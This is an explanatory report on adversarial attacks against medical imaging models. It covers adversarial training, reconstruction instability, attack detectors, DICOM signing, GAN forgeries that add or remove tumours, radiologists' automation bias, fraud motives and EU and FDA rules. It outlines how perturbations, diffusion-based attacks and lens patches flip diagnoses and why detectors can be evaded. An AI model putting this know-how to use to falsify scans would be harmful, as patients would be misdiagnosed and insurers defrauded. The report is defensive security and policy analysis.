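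Adversarial training may reduce medical models' performance less when they have more training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, found that it clearly lowered the AUC on small collections of knee MRI and lung CT scans, but less so on 191,027 chest X-rays. To close the remaining gap, they changed the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals. Attacked images produce different signals from unaltered ones, so the team gave each kind its own scaling values. On the X-rays, the resulting model's AUC did not differ significantly from an ordinary model's except for pneumonia, perhaps because only 2.4% of the X-rays showed it.

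It isn't clear that using two sets of scaling values makes a model accurate and robust at the same time. The model has good accuracy on clean images with one set and a smoother loss surface with the other, but a hospital doesn't know in advance whether an image has been altered. On the kidney slides, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the two-set method made the ResNet no more robust than plain adversarial training did.

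### What the cost means for screening

Suppose that a screening programme examines 100,000 people, 600 of whom have cancer. If adversarial training lowers balanced accuracy by 2 to 12 points, and the loss falls equally on sick and healthy people, the model will miss 12 to 72 more cancers and raise about 2,000 to 12,000 more false alarms. If the whole loss falls on the people with cancer, it will miss 24 to 144 more cancers. The 2-to-12-point range comes from models that weren't built for screening, so these figures show only the scale of the problem.

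In return, the programme catches some cancers that an attacker would otherwise hide. Let c be the fall in the detection rate on unaltered scans, and let r be the share of attacked cancers that the retrained model still detects. If an ordinary model detects no attacked cancers at all, the retrained model finds more cancers overall only when the attacked share of cancer scans, a, satisfies

$$a > \frac{c}{c+r}$$

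With the bowel tissue results as a stand-in, c is 0.125 and r is 0.574, so attackers would have to alter about 18% of all cancer scans before retraining the model reduced the number of missed cancers. If c is only 0.02 and r is 0.65, the threshold is about 3%, or 18 of the 600 cancers. A programme that expects attacks on a smaller share of cancer scans would miss more cancers if it retrained its model.

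Adversarial training could be more worthwhile if it also protects against everyday changes to images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* also tested its models on images with added noise, blur, compression and other corruptions. Adversarial training raised balanced accuracy on these images from 24.9% to 45.8% for bowel tissue and from 27.7% to 60.9% for retinal scans. Based on these figures, it would raise overall accuracy if more than about 37% of tissue images or 24% of retinal scans were corrupted in these ways. It did not help with pneumonia X-rays. The ordinary models had not been trained on corrupted copies of images, which might give the same protection with a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images.

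These experiments are the best support for the first meaning of "over-optimised", that a model is brittle because its developers trained it only for average accuracy. Changing the training objective removed much of the brittleness, and most of the models that became more robust also became less accurate.

### Scan reconstruction

Networks also help make the images that doctors and classifiers read. An MRI or CT scanner records measurements, and software computes an image from them. Taking fewer measurements makes an MRI scan faster and can lower the radiation dose in CT, and a trained network can fill in what is missing. If the network is unstable, the image itself comes out wrong.

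In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), Antun and colleagues tested six image-reconstruction networks and found three kinds of failure. Tiny computed perturbations of the image or the measurements could cause severe artefacts in the reconstructed picture. A small real change, such as a tumour, could fail to appear. With some networks, taking more measurements made the picture worse. Not all the networks had all three problems. The team released its test as software for developers and for regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

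*The troublesome kernel* (2020) explains why some of this is unavoidable. The scanner turns an image x into measurements y = Ax, where A describes the scanner. When there are fewer measurements than pixels, different images can produce the same measurements, and the differences that the scanner can't see make up the "kernel" of A. Take two images that differ by an amount d, for instance because one contains a small tumour, and whose measurements differ by only η. If a method reconstructs each image with an error of at most e, its two outputs must differ by at least d − 2e. It therefore magnifies the difference between the measurements by a factor of at least

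$$\frac{d-2e}{\eta}$$

Suppose two images differ by d = 1, their measurements differ by η = 0.01, and a method reconstructs each image with an error of at most e = 0.1. The method then magnifies the difference between the measurements by a factor of at least 80, so a small measurement error can make a tumour appear or disappear. A method could avoid this by returning the image halfway between the two in both cases, but its error on each would then be 0.5. If the measurements are identical, no method can get both images right.

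The limit applies to every reconstruction method, whether or not it uses a neural network. A conservative method leaves out details that the measurements don't support. Training a network to match its training images as closely as possible rewards adding such details anyway, and the network may copy a detail from one patient's anatomy into another's image. The paper shows that these failures, where they occur, are not rare, and that standard training may encourage them.

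This proof is the strongest argument that too much optimisation for accuracy causes instability, because beyond a certain point a model can only become more accurate by guessing what the scanner did not record. The proof doesn't apply to a classifier reading an attacked X-ray, because the image usually still contains the evidence of disease.

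## Trials of automatic detectors and human readers

A hospital that doesn't want to lose accuracy by retraining its model could instead try to catch altered images or wrong diagnoses. Software might recognise an altered image, or a doctor might notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit the scan. Software detectors do well against attacks that aren't designed to evade them. Doctors are less reliable than one might expect, even when the scan looks normal.

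### How a detector works

As an image passes through a network, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. On real scans, some activations tend to rise and fall together. Suppose one responds to a dense mass and another to the ragged edge that malignant masses often have. A perturbation might raise the first without raising the second. Both numbers would still be within their normal ranges, but real scans rarely produce that combination.

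A simple classifier can learn to tell attacked scans from unaltered ones by their combinations of activations, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Another option is to train a whole network to sort the images directly into altered and unaltered.

*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) compared both approaches on the three cancer tasks that the same group had used to test adversarial training. Two detectors were complete networks, a ResNet50 and a DenseNet-121, and the other three were simple classifiers that used a DenseNet-121's activations. The team trained all five on images altered with the basic iterative method and tested them on three kinds of attack. The table gives the share of images that each detector correctly identified as altered or unaltered for PGD attacks with an epsilon of 0.004, about one grey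 level if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1. Half the images were unaltered, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 94.1% | 75.6% | 93.9% |
| Support vector machine on activations | 92.6% | 74.4% | 83.9% |
| Random forest on activations | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

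The complete networks were almost perfect on CT and mammography, but logistic regression did better than both on MRI. The random forest had the worst result, 58.8% on mammograms altered with the one-step attack.

Larger perturbations were easier to detect. Joel and colleagues find this reassuring, because the small perturbations that a detector misses also fool the classifier less often. But an attacker may only need to change one patient's diagnosis, and some images are so close to the decision boundary that a very small perturbation is enough.

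The team also measured how much a detector helps the diagnostic model. On an equal mix of unaltered and attacked CT scans, the model alone was right 50.6% of the time. When the ResNet50 detector first removed the scans it judged to be altered, accuracy rose to 75.6%, about the same as on unaltered scans. On MRI, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 74.1%, still far below the model's 92.4% on unaltered scans. These figures leave out the attacked scans that the detector removed, and those patients still need a diagnosis from a doctor or a new scan.

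Real attacks would alter far fewer than half of all scans. If attackers altered 10 of every 100,000 scans, a detector that caught all 10 but also flagged 1% of the unaltered scans would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so 99% of its warnings would be wrong. Staff might soon start to ignore the warnings.

The attacks were computed only to fool the classifier, as in Ma and colleagues' tests. Detectors that do well in fixed tests like this one have failed against attacks designed to evade them too. Joel and colleagues describe an arms race between new defences and attacks meant to get around them, and conclude that clinicians should supervise diagnostic models closely.

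### Signing images at the scanner

A digital signature can reveal tampering without any knowledge of how the attack works. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has included an optional signature for years. According to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the security part of the standard, the device that creates an image can compute a short fingerprint of the pixel data and encrypt it with a private key. Software that receives the file can then recompute the fingerprint and check that the two match. Changing one pixel by one grey level changes the fingerprint, so the check catches invisible perturbations as easily as obvious ones.

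Having the scanner sign each image would reveal changes made in the hospital's archive or on its network, provided that the diagnostic software checks every signature and rejects files without one. It wouldn't reveal changes made before the scanner signs the image, by someone who has stolen the key, or inside the diagnostic software after the check. A clinic that wants a false diagnosis for financial reasons may own both the scanner and the key.

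Routine processing, such as resizing an image or compressing it with some loss of detail, also changes the pixels, so the original signature no longer matches. A blurred or noisy scan can carry a valid signature, so signing does not address errors that ordinary imaging causes.

Few hospitals seem to have had the choice of using the DICOM standard's security features. A specialist quoted in Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* says that manufacturers have not implemented most of them. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* (2020), which covers hospital image archives, also found that many available protections were not commonly used.

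### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough test of whether doctors can spot altered images, in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They trained a VGG11 network to distinguish the cancer cases from the others, and it reached an AUC of 0.82 on test images.

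The team then trained two image generators, one to insert cancer-like tissue into healthy mammograms and one to remove it from mammograms that showed cancer. Each generator was part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images, another is trained to tell them from real ones, and both improve through this competition.

The diagnostic model classified 363 of the 438 real test images correctly. After the alterations, it misclassified 251 of those 363, or 69.1%. Removing signs of cancer changed the model's classification more often than adding them. The model classified 42 of 44 cancerous mammograms as healthy after the generator removed the suspicious tissue, and 209 of 319 healthy mammograms as cancerous after the generator added some.

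Five breast-imaging specialists then tried to identify the altered images. Four were attending radiologists with 7 to 14 years of experience in the field, and the fifth was a fellow with less than a year. They labelled each image "real", "not real" or "unsure", in five sessions:

1. They looked at 100 real mammograms, knowing that all were real, to get used to the reduced resolution.
2. They judged another 100 real mammograms without being told what the set contained.
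3. They judged 436 images, half of them altered.
4. They studied 100 teaching examples, each showing a real mammogram, its altered version and the difference between the two, with no further explanation.
5. They judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

The table gives the share of real and altered images that each reader labelled correctly before and after the teaching session.

| Reader (years of experience) | Real, before | Altered, before | Real, after | Altered, after |
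|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 94% | 29% | 85% | 30% |
| 2 (13) | 65% | 51% | 49% | 65% |
| 3 (12) | 100% | 35% | 97% | 51% |
| 4 (7) | 94% | 71% | 95% | 70% |
| 5 (under 1) | 61% | 44% | 65% | 27% |

Before the teaching session, the readers identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images, and the best of them was not the most experienced. Only Reader 3 clearly improved after the session, although Zhou and colleagues say that the teaching showed promise. Reader 2 caught more altered images, mainly by judging more images of both kinds to be altered, and afterwards recognised only half of the real ones. Reader 5 got worse. Overall accuracy, averaged over the five readers, was 64.2% before the session and 63.6% after it. A longer course with explanations might do better.

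Readers who suspect tampering can misjudge images that nobody has tampered with. In the second session, where every image was real, three of the five readers recognised only 53% to 60% of them as real.

### Why this differs from invisible noise

Zhou's generators changed the visible evidence of disease, whereas an invisible perturbation leaves it intact. If a generator has removed a tumour from a mammogram, "healthy" may be the correct reading of the altered image, although it is still wrong for the patient. The model's results fit this explanation. When the altered images were scored by what they were meant to show, its AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on real images. The 69.1% therefore measures how well the forgeries worked and gives little information about how brittle the model is.

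The readers also had a different task. They had to decide whether an image was genuine, not whether it showed cancer, so the experiment doesn't show how often the forgeries would have led them to a wrong diagnosis. It also doesn't show whether they could see a perturbation of one or two grey levels. Joel and colleagues cite an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which software was far better than human specialists at detecting small perturbations in chest X-rays and retinal photographs.

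The August 2026 study *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* describes an attack that falls between adding invisible noise and forging disease. The attack adds noise to a compressed version of a real X-ray, then has an image generator rebuild the picture using a short text prompt that contains a made-up word. It adjusts how the text is turned into numbers until the rebuilt X-ray changes the diagnostic model's diagnosis, leaving both the generator and the diagnostic model unchanged.

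For atelectasis, this lowered the AUC of three networks from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. The clinical reading of these images rarely changed, so most of the networks' new answers were probably mistakes. But only one clinician seems to have assessed the images, and the paper calls for a larger test with several radiologists.

The paper also reports that its attack did more damage than PGD. That comparison is doubtful, because the paper's PGD attack lowered one network's AUC only from 0.756 to 0.745, even though it left visible patterns on the X-rays. Finlayson and colleagues' PGD attack had reduced the AUC to zero on all three of their tasks.

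RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) concerns entirely synthetic X-rays. Once 17 radiologists knew that some of the images were fake, they told them apart from real ones with an average accuracy of 75%.

### Whether doctors overrule a wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues suggest that an expert may easily catch an attack with invisible noise, because the model's wrong answer doesn't match what the image shows, but they didn't test this. To a radiologist, such a case would be like any other software mistake, with wrong advice beside a scan that looks unaltered. Experiments on wrong advice are therefore useful evidence, although the ones described here used planted errors or a product's ordinary mistakes, not diagnoses changed by an attack.

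Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that guides the next step, such as routine screening or a biopsy. The advice was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave them reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists categorized correctly.

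| Experience | Advice correct | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, chose the wrong category more often than the right one when the AI's advice was wrong. The figures compare different mammograms, not the same ones with and without advice, so harder cases could explain some of the gap. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a wrong diagnosis, since neighbouring categories can lead to similar care.

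A later experiment in Milan, led by Filippo Pesapane, found a smaller effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and that the researchers shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category without telling them. When the advice came first, the readers followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1% of cases. The rate was 41.7% in the least experienced group and 30.0% in the most experienced, but each group had only two readers, so the difference is uncertain.

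Heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI system lowered the overall rate to 17.8%, but this may not carry over to an attack. The researchers had altered only the recommendation, so the heatmap presumably still reflected the system's original reading and could reveal the error. An adversarial perturbation can change the heatmap as well as the recommendation. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, because the readers saw the same mammograms in all three phases and the heatmaps came last.

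### Missed disease and false alarms

Real mistakes by a commercial product can have a large effect on readers too. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme interpret 60 mammograms alone, and then again at least six weeks later with a product made by Lunit. The readers had a median of 14 years of experience. The set included 14 cancers the software had missed. The median reader found 71% of these alone but only 39% with the software. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixated on these images slightly less often when using the software.

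The software's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39% when they used the software. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software marked three places on a normal mammogram, but with suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the software, and two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience working with AI, so their habits could change with use.

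Other studies found that false alarms do mislead doctors. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, planted 12 wrong results among 90 chest X-rays and analysed the answers of five radiologists, who had to decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists missed 2.7% of the four cancers that the supposed AI called normal when they had no advice, and 33.0% when they saw its advice. Their false alarm rate on the eight healthy X-rays that it called abnormal rose from 51.4% to 86.0%. The advice was only "normal" or "abnormal", with no low score to signal doubt.

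Experience may matter more for false alarms than for missed disease. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested nine readers on brain scans that a commercial product had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers were certain that a marked place showed no aneurysm in 63.3% of readings without the software and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers were certain in 63.3% of readings both with and without it.

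An attack that hides disease therefore seems more dangerous than one that creates a false finding, at least where experienced doctors check the results. A false mark directs the doctor to a particular place, where they may see that nothing is wrong. If a mark is missing, the doctor has to search the whole image to find the disease.

### Changing how doctors see the advice

Small changes in how the AI's results were presented made some difference in Bernstein's experiment. When the supposed AI drew a box around each suspicious area, the radiologists missed the four cancers it had called normal 20.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% without boxes. Those four X-rays had no box, so the benefit may have come from the time and attention the boxes saved on other images. When the radiologists believed the AI result would not stay in the patient's file, their false alarm rate fell from 86.0% to 80.5%,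 perhaps because they had fewer legal worries. Two of Kim's readers also said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding by the software even if they doubted it.

Pesapane's team suggests that radiologists should record their own reading before they see the AI's advice, but the team's results give only weak support for relying on this alone. When wrong advice came after a first reading, radiologists still changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% of cases, almost as often as they followed wrong advice that came first.

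## Hospitals, products and regulation

A brittle model exposes a hospital to a security risk and a reliability risk. The security risk is that someone deliberately alters a scan to change its diagnosis. It depends on whether anyone has the motive and the access, and on the model's robust accuracy under a strong attack, because an attacker looks for the worst perturbation. The reliability risk is that ordinary variation, such as a new scanner or a compressed file, changes the diagnosis. It depends on how often this happens with real equipment.

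*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers, makes a similar distinction for software faults. In ordinary testing, a manufacturer may decide not to fix a fault that is unlikely to occur, but in security testing it may have to fix the same fault because an attacker can trigger it on purpose. A perturbation that would arise by chance once in a trillion scans is a fault of this kind.

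### Products and incidents

The evidence on certified products mostly concerns reliability, as in the test of Moleanalyzer-Pro on repeat images of skin lesions. The commercial models that researchers attacked, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are general-purpose systems. Most of the strongest attacks were on networks that researchers trained themselves. A manufacturer may have trained its product on more varied scans, and the product may process images in ways that weaken an attack, so those results don't show how accurate it would be under attack.

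Outsiders could run some of the missing tests without the manufacturer's help. In principle, anyone who can use a product can submit a scan, compress it slightly and submit it again. A full-access attack is harder to test because manufacturers usually keep the weights private.

There is broader evidence that models become less reliable when they move between hospitals. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021), a review written partly at the AI vendor DeepTek, describes several ways this happens. In one study it cites, a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from two hospitals had learned to use the difference in pneumonia rates between them instead of the relevant signs in the image. In another, careful image processing failed to remove the traces of particular scanners. A model can also get worse at a hospital where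 it is already in use, as equipment, patients and procedures change. Not all of these failures are flips in the strict sense, because the patients differ between hospitals as well as the images.

Monitoring can catch some of these failures. The ICE Community reports that the American College of Radiology approved recommended practices for imaging AI in 2026 and published the technical framework for Assess-AI, a registry that helps hospitals track how well their AI performs. A registry could reveal a lasting decline after a hospital replaces a scanner, but it would probably miss a few diagnoses flipped by deliberate attacks. Suppose a model reads 50,000 scans a year and gets 95% of them right. It makes about 2,500 mistakes, and chance typically moves that total up or down by about 49, so ten more mistakes caused by attacks would not stand out.

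Hospitals do suffer cyberattacks. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that at least 289 cybersecurity incidents affected healthcare providers in the EU in 2024, more than in any other essential sector. In the US, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at healthcare organisations in 2025. Ransomware locks files until the victim pays and a breach exposes private data, so neither requires the attacker to change a diagnosis.

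Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), told Healthcare in Europe that nobody has published data on successful attacks on hospital radiology departments. He also said such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to check without published data. Researchers made all the adversarial perturbations in the experiments on medical images, and this evidence includes no confirmed case of one in a patient's care.

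A real case of tampering could easily go unrecorded. The scan would look normal, and the wrong diagnosis would look like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. To prove tampering, the hospital would need an untouched original or a digital fingerprint of it, and it may have neither. If a doctor corrected the diagnosis in time, there would be no injury to report. Anyone who profited from the wrong diagnosis would have reason to keep quiet. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that tampering hasn't happened, though it gives no reason to think it has.

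### The argument from fraud

Finlayson and colleagues argue that medicine gives people unusually strong financial reasons to fool a model. In the US, payment for a patient's care often depends on the diagnostic codes the doctor or hospital submits. Some doctors and hospitals submit codes that pay more than the patient's condition justifies, and insurers respond by requiring proof, such as a particular test result. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring a model's confirmation too. Anyone who could secretly control the model's answer could then control the payment. The paper cites one estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011.

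These examples are hypothetical, although one starts from a real case. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer required a model to confirm that each operation was necessary, such a doctor could perturb the photographs to get the answer he wanted. He could do this only for borderline moles, on which experts disagree anyway, so a human reviewer would find nothing clearly wrong.

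In another example, a company testing a cancer drug perturbs CT scans so that a model measures the tumours as shrinking. The company would have a strong financial motive, because a study that the paper cites put the median revenue from a cancer drug at up to $1.67 billion about four years after approval. Insurers could cheat as well. If the rules required an insurer to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic retinopathy, it could add noise to the mildest positive images and pay for fewer operations.

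The fraud figures show that people cheat for money in medicine, but not that they would do it by altering images to fool a model. Each example also depends on a model whose answer largely decides a payment or an approval. Where a doctor decides and the model only advises, changing the model's answer is worth much less to a fraudster.

The main objection is that anyone who can alter pixels can probably do something easier, such as falsifying the written record or submitting a scan from another patient who really has the disease. Finlayson and colleagues reply that an insurer's software could detect a swapped scan, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search all past submissions for images of the same person under another name. A perturbed image would pass both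 checks because it still shows the right patient.

This reply is good when someone cheats the same insurer repeatedly, but weaker for a single swap, when the insurer has no earlier image of either patient. Image generators have given fraudsters another option since 2018. Zhou and colleagues trained generators that could add signs of cancer to a patient's own mammogram or remove them. Such a forgery might keep enough of the patient's anatomy to pass an identity check, and it would give a human reviewer visible evidence for the false diagnosis.

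Finlayson and colleagues don't discuss falsifying the record. How much this part of the objection matters depends on who runs the model. If an insurer runs it on an image that a clinic submits, a false note in the clinic's records won't change the model's output, so the fraudster has to tamper with the image. Inside a hospital, an intruder who can reach the image archive may also be able to reach the reports, where editing a few words changes the diagnosis directly. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to malicious hacking than to billing fraud.

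### Between the scanner and the model

A scan passes through several computers before a model analyzes it. The scanner reconstructs an image from its measurements and sends it to the hospital's image archive, known as a PACS. The hospital may keep another copy in a long-term archive. The diagnostic software and the radiologist's workstation then fetch the image from one of these archives.

The American College of Radiology and SIIM issued joint security guidelines, *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025). They replace a 2019 document, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. Four of the authors spoke at SIIM's 2026 meeting, and Healthcare in Europe lists the points where data are at risk: ordering the scan, the radiology department's information system, the scanner, the PACS,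 the archives, the workstation, report writing and other radiology software.

Only some of these could be used to flip a model's diagnosis. A change in the scanner, the archives or the software that forwards images will reach the model if it happens before the model reads the file. Scan orders and reports are mostly text, so tampering with them alters the record but not the image. A change that affects only the radiologist's display can mislead the radiologist but not the model.

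Reza Forghani, another speaker, warned about stolen passwords and about USB drives and discs, which can carry malicious software into a hospital. He also said that AI tools can affect how a scanner reconstructs an image, and can add or remove artefacts. Perturbations are also harder to detect in images on a disc from elsewhere, because the receiving hospital may have no originals to compare them with.

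A perturbation added early must still work after all later processing of the image. For example, a product may shrink a large X-ray to a few hundred pixels across, which would blur much of a fine pattern. An attacker who knows the processing steps can allow for them when computing the perturbation.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest having the imaging device store a fingerprint of each image when it captures the image, which is the same idea as signing images at the scanner. They also suggest sending raw images to an independent organisation for analysis, so that neither the clinic nor the insurer can alter them. One of their own examples would defeat both measures. An eye doctor could stick a small patterned patch on the camera lens, so that even the raw photographs would contain the attack.

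Any such change would probably spread slowly. Finlayson and colleagues point out that most US hospitals in 2013 still used a system of diagnostic codes from 1978, even though its replacement had come out in 1990.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes most AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Under paragraph 4, they must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers attacks and names adversarial examples, which it defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Manufacturers must take measures against them "where appropriate".

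In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret Article 15(4) as covering unintentional causes and Article 15(5) as covering deliberate ones. Noise or a new X-ray machine would fall under the first, and a computed perturbation under the second. This closely matches the distinction between reliability and security, but Nolte and colleagues see a conflict with the older EU Cybersecurity Act, which treats both kinds of cause as cybersecurity. A certificate under that act can count as proof that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, so it is unclear which definition applies.

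They also note that the AI Act regulates whole systems, while researchers mostly test models. A manufacturer might therefore argue that a brittle model is acceptable inside a system that checks image signatures and has a doctor review every result. Radiologists often followed wrong advice in experiments, so a regulator would have good reason to ask for evidence that the doctor's review catches the model's mistakes.

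Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase describes an outside intruder better than a clinic that alters its own scans, although the clause on adversarial examples doesn't specify who makes them. The people who most worry Finlayson and colleagues are often authorised to handle the images.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum robust accuracy, no perturbation size (epsilon) for testing and no list of attacks. Instead, it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Manufacturers must state a product's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to state its robustness. A hospital could therefore learn a product's AUC without learning how often slightly compressing a scan changes the product's answer.

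Technical standards may eventually fill in the details. The Commission asked European standards bodies to write them by April 2025, including standards for robustness and cybersecurity. Once the Commission accepts a standard, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it complies with the law. Nolte and colleagues expected the work to take a few more years.

The requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that an amending law of July 2026 set the date at 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. This category includes most AI-enabled medical devices, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*. The Commission had wanted the date to depend on whether standards were ready, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, chose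 a fixed date. The duties could therefore begin before anyone has agreed how to measure robustness.

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This exemption could discourage improvements if retraining a product to resist perturbations counts as a significant change.

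How much of Article 15 will apply to medical devices is also uncertain. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to a different part of the Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission added them through a separate legal act. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and the Council decided against the move in May 2026 and concludes that it won't happen.

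The Commission appears to disagree, saying in a statement in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that the agreement does not affect its proposal to revise medical device law. The German Medical Association (2026) still opposed the move in July and wants lawmakers either to drop it or to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into medical device law. Separately, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act requirements it may limit because device law already protects patients at least as well.

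### FDA guidance in the United States

The 3 February 2026 version of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that manufacturers test their products' security and submit the results with their applications to sell the products. The tests include penetration testing, in which experts try to break in, and fuzz testing, which feeds software malformed or unexpected inputs. The FDA also recommends repeating security tests after release, for example once a year. The guidance is not binding, but it explains how manufacturers can meet their legal duties.

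The guidance also lists "robustness" among these tests, but in reference to malformed and unexpected inputs. An adversarially perturbed X-ray is a valid file with ordinary pixel values. Fuzz testing would probably miss it, because small random changes rarely flip a diagnosis. A manufacturer's model could therefore pass conventional security tests even if its accuracy under adversarial attack is zero, unless the testers also used gradient-based or transfer attacks.

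A second document, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), deals with AI directly. It came out as a draft in January 2025, and the agency's website still marked it as a draft in July 2026. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the draft's list of threats includes "model evasion", in which someone crafts an input to deceive the model. The list also includes overfitting and performance drift, which can happen without an attacker. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points manufacturers who want more detail to AAMI CR515:2025, a guide to working out how someone might attack a medical device that uses machine learning.

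The testing section of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance sets no pass mark for robustness, and the AI guidance can't impose one while it is a draft. A useful pass mark would need to specify the attack as well as the epsilon and the pixel scale. Otherwise, a manufacturer could test its product only with a weak one-step attack and report a flattering figure. Reliability would need a separate test with its own limits, such as a maximum share of diagnoses that may change when a hospital compresses its files or photographs the same mole twice.
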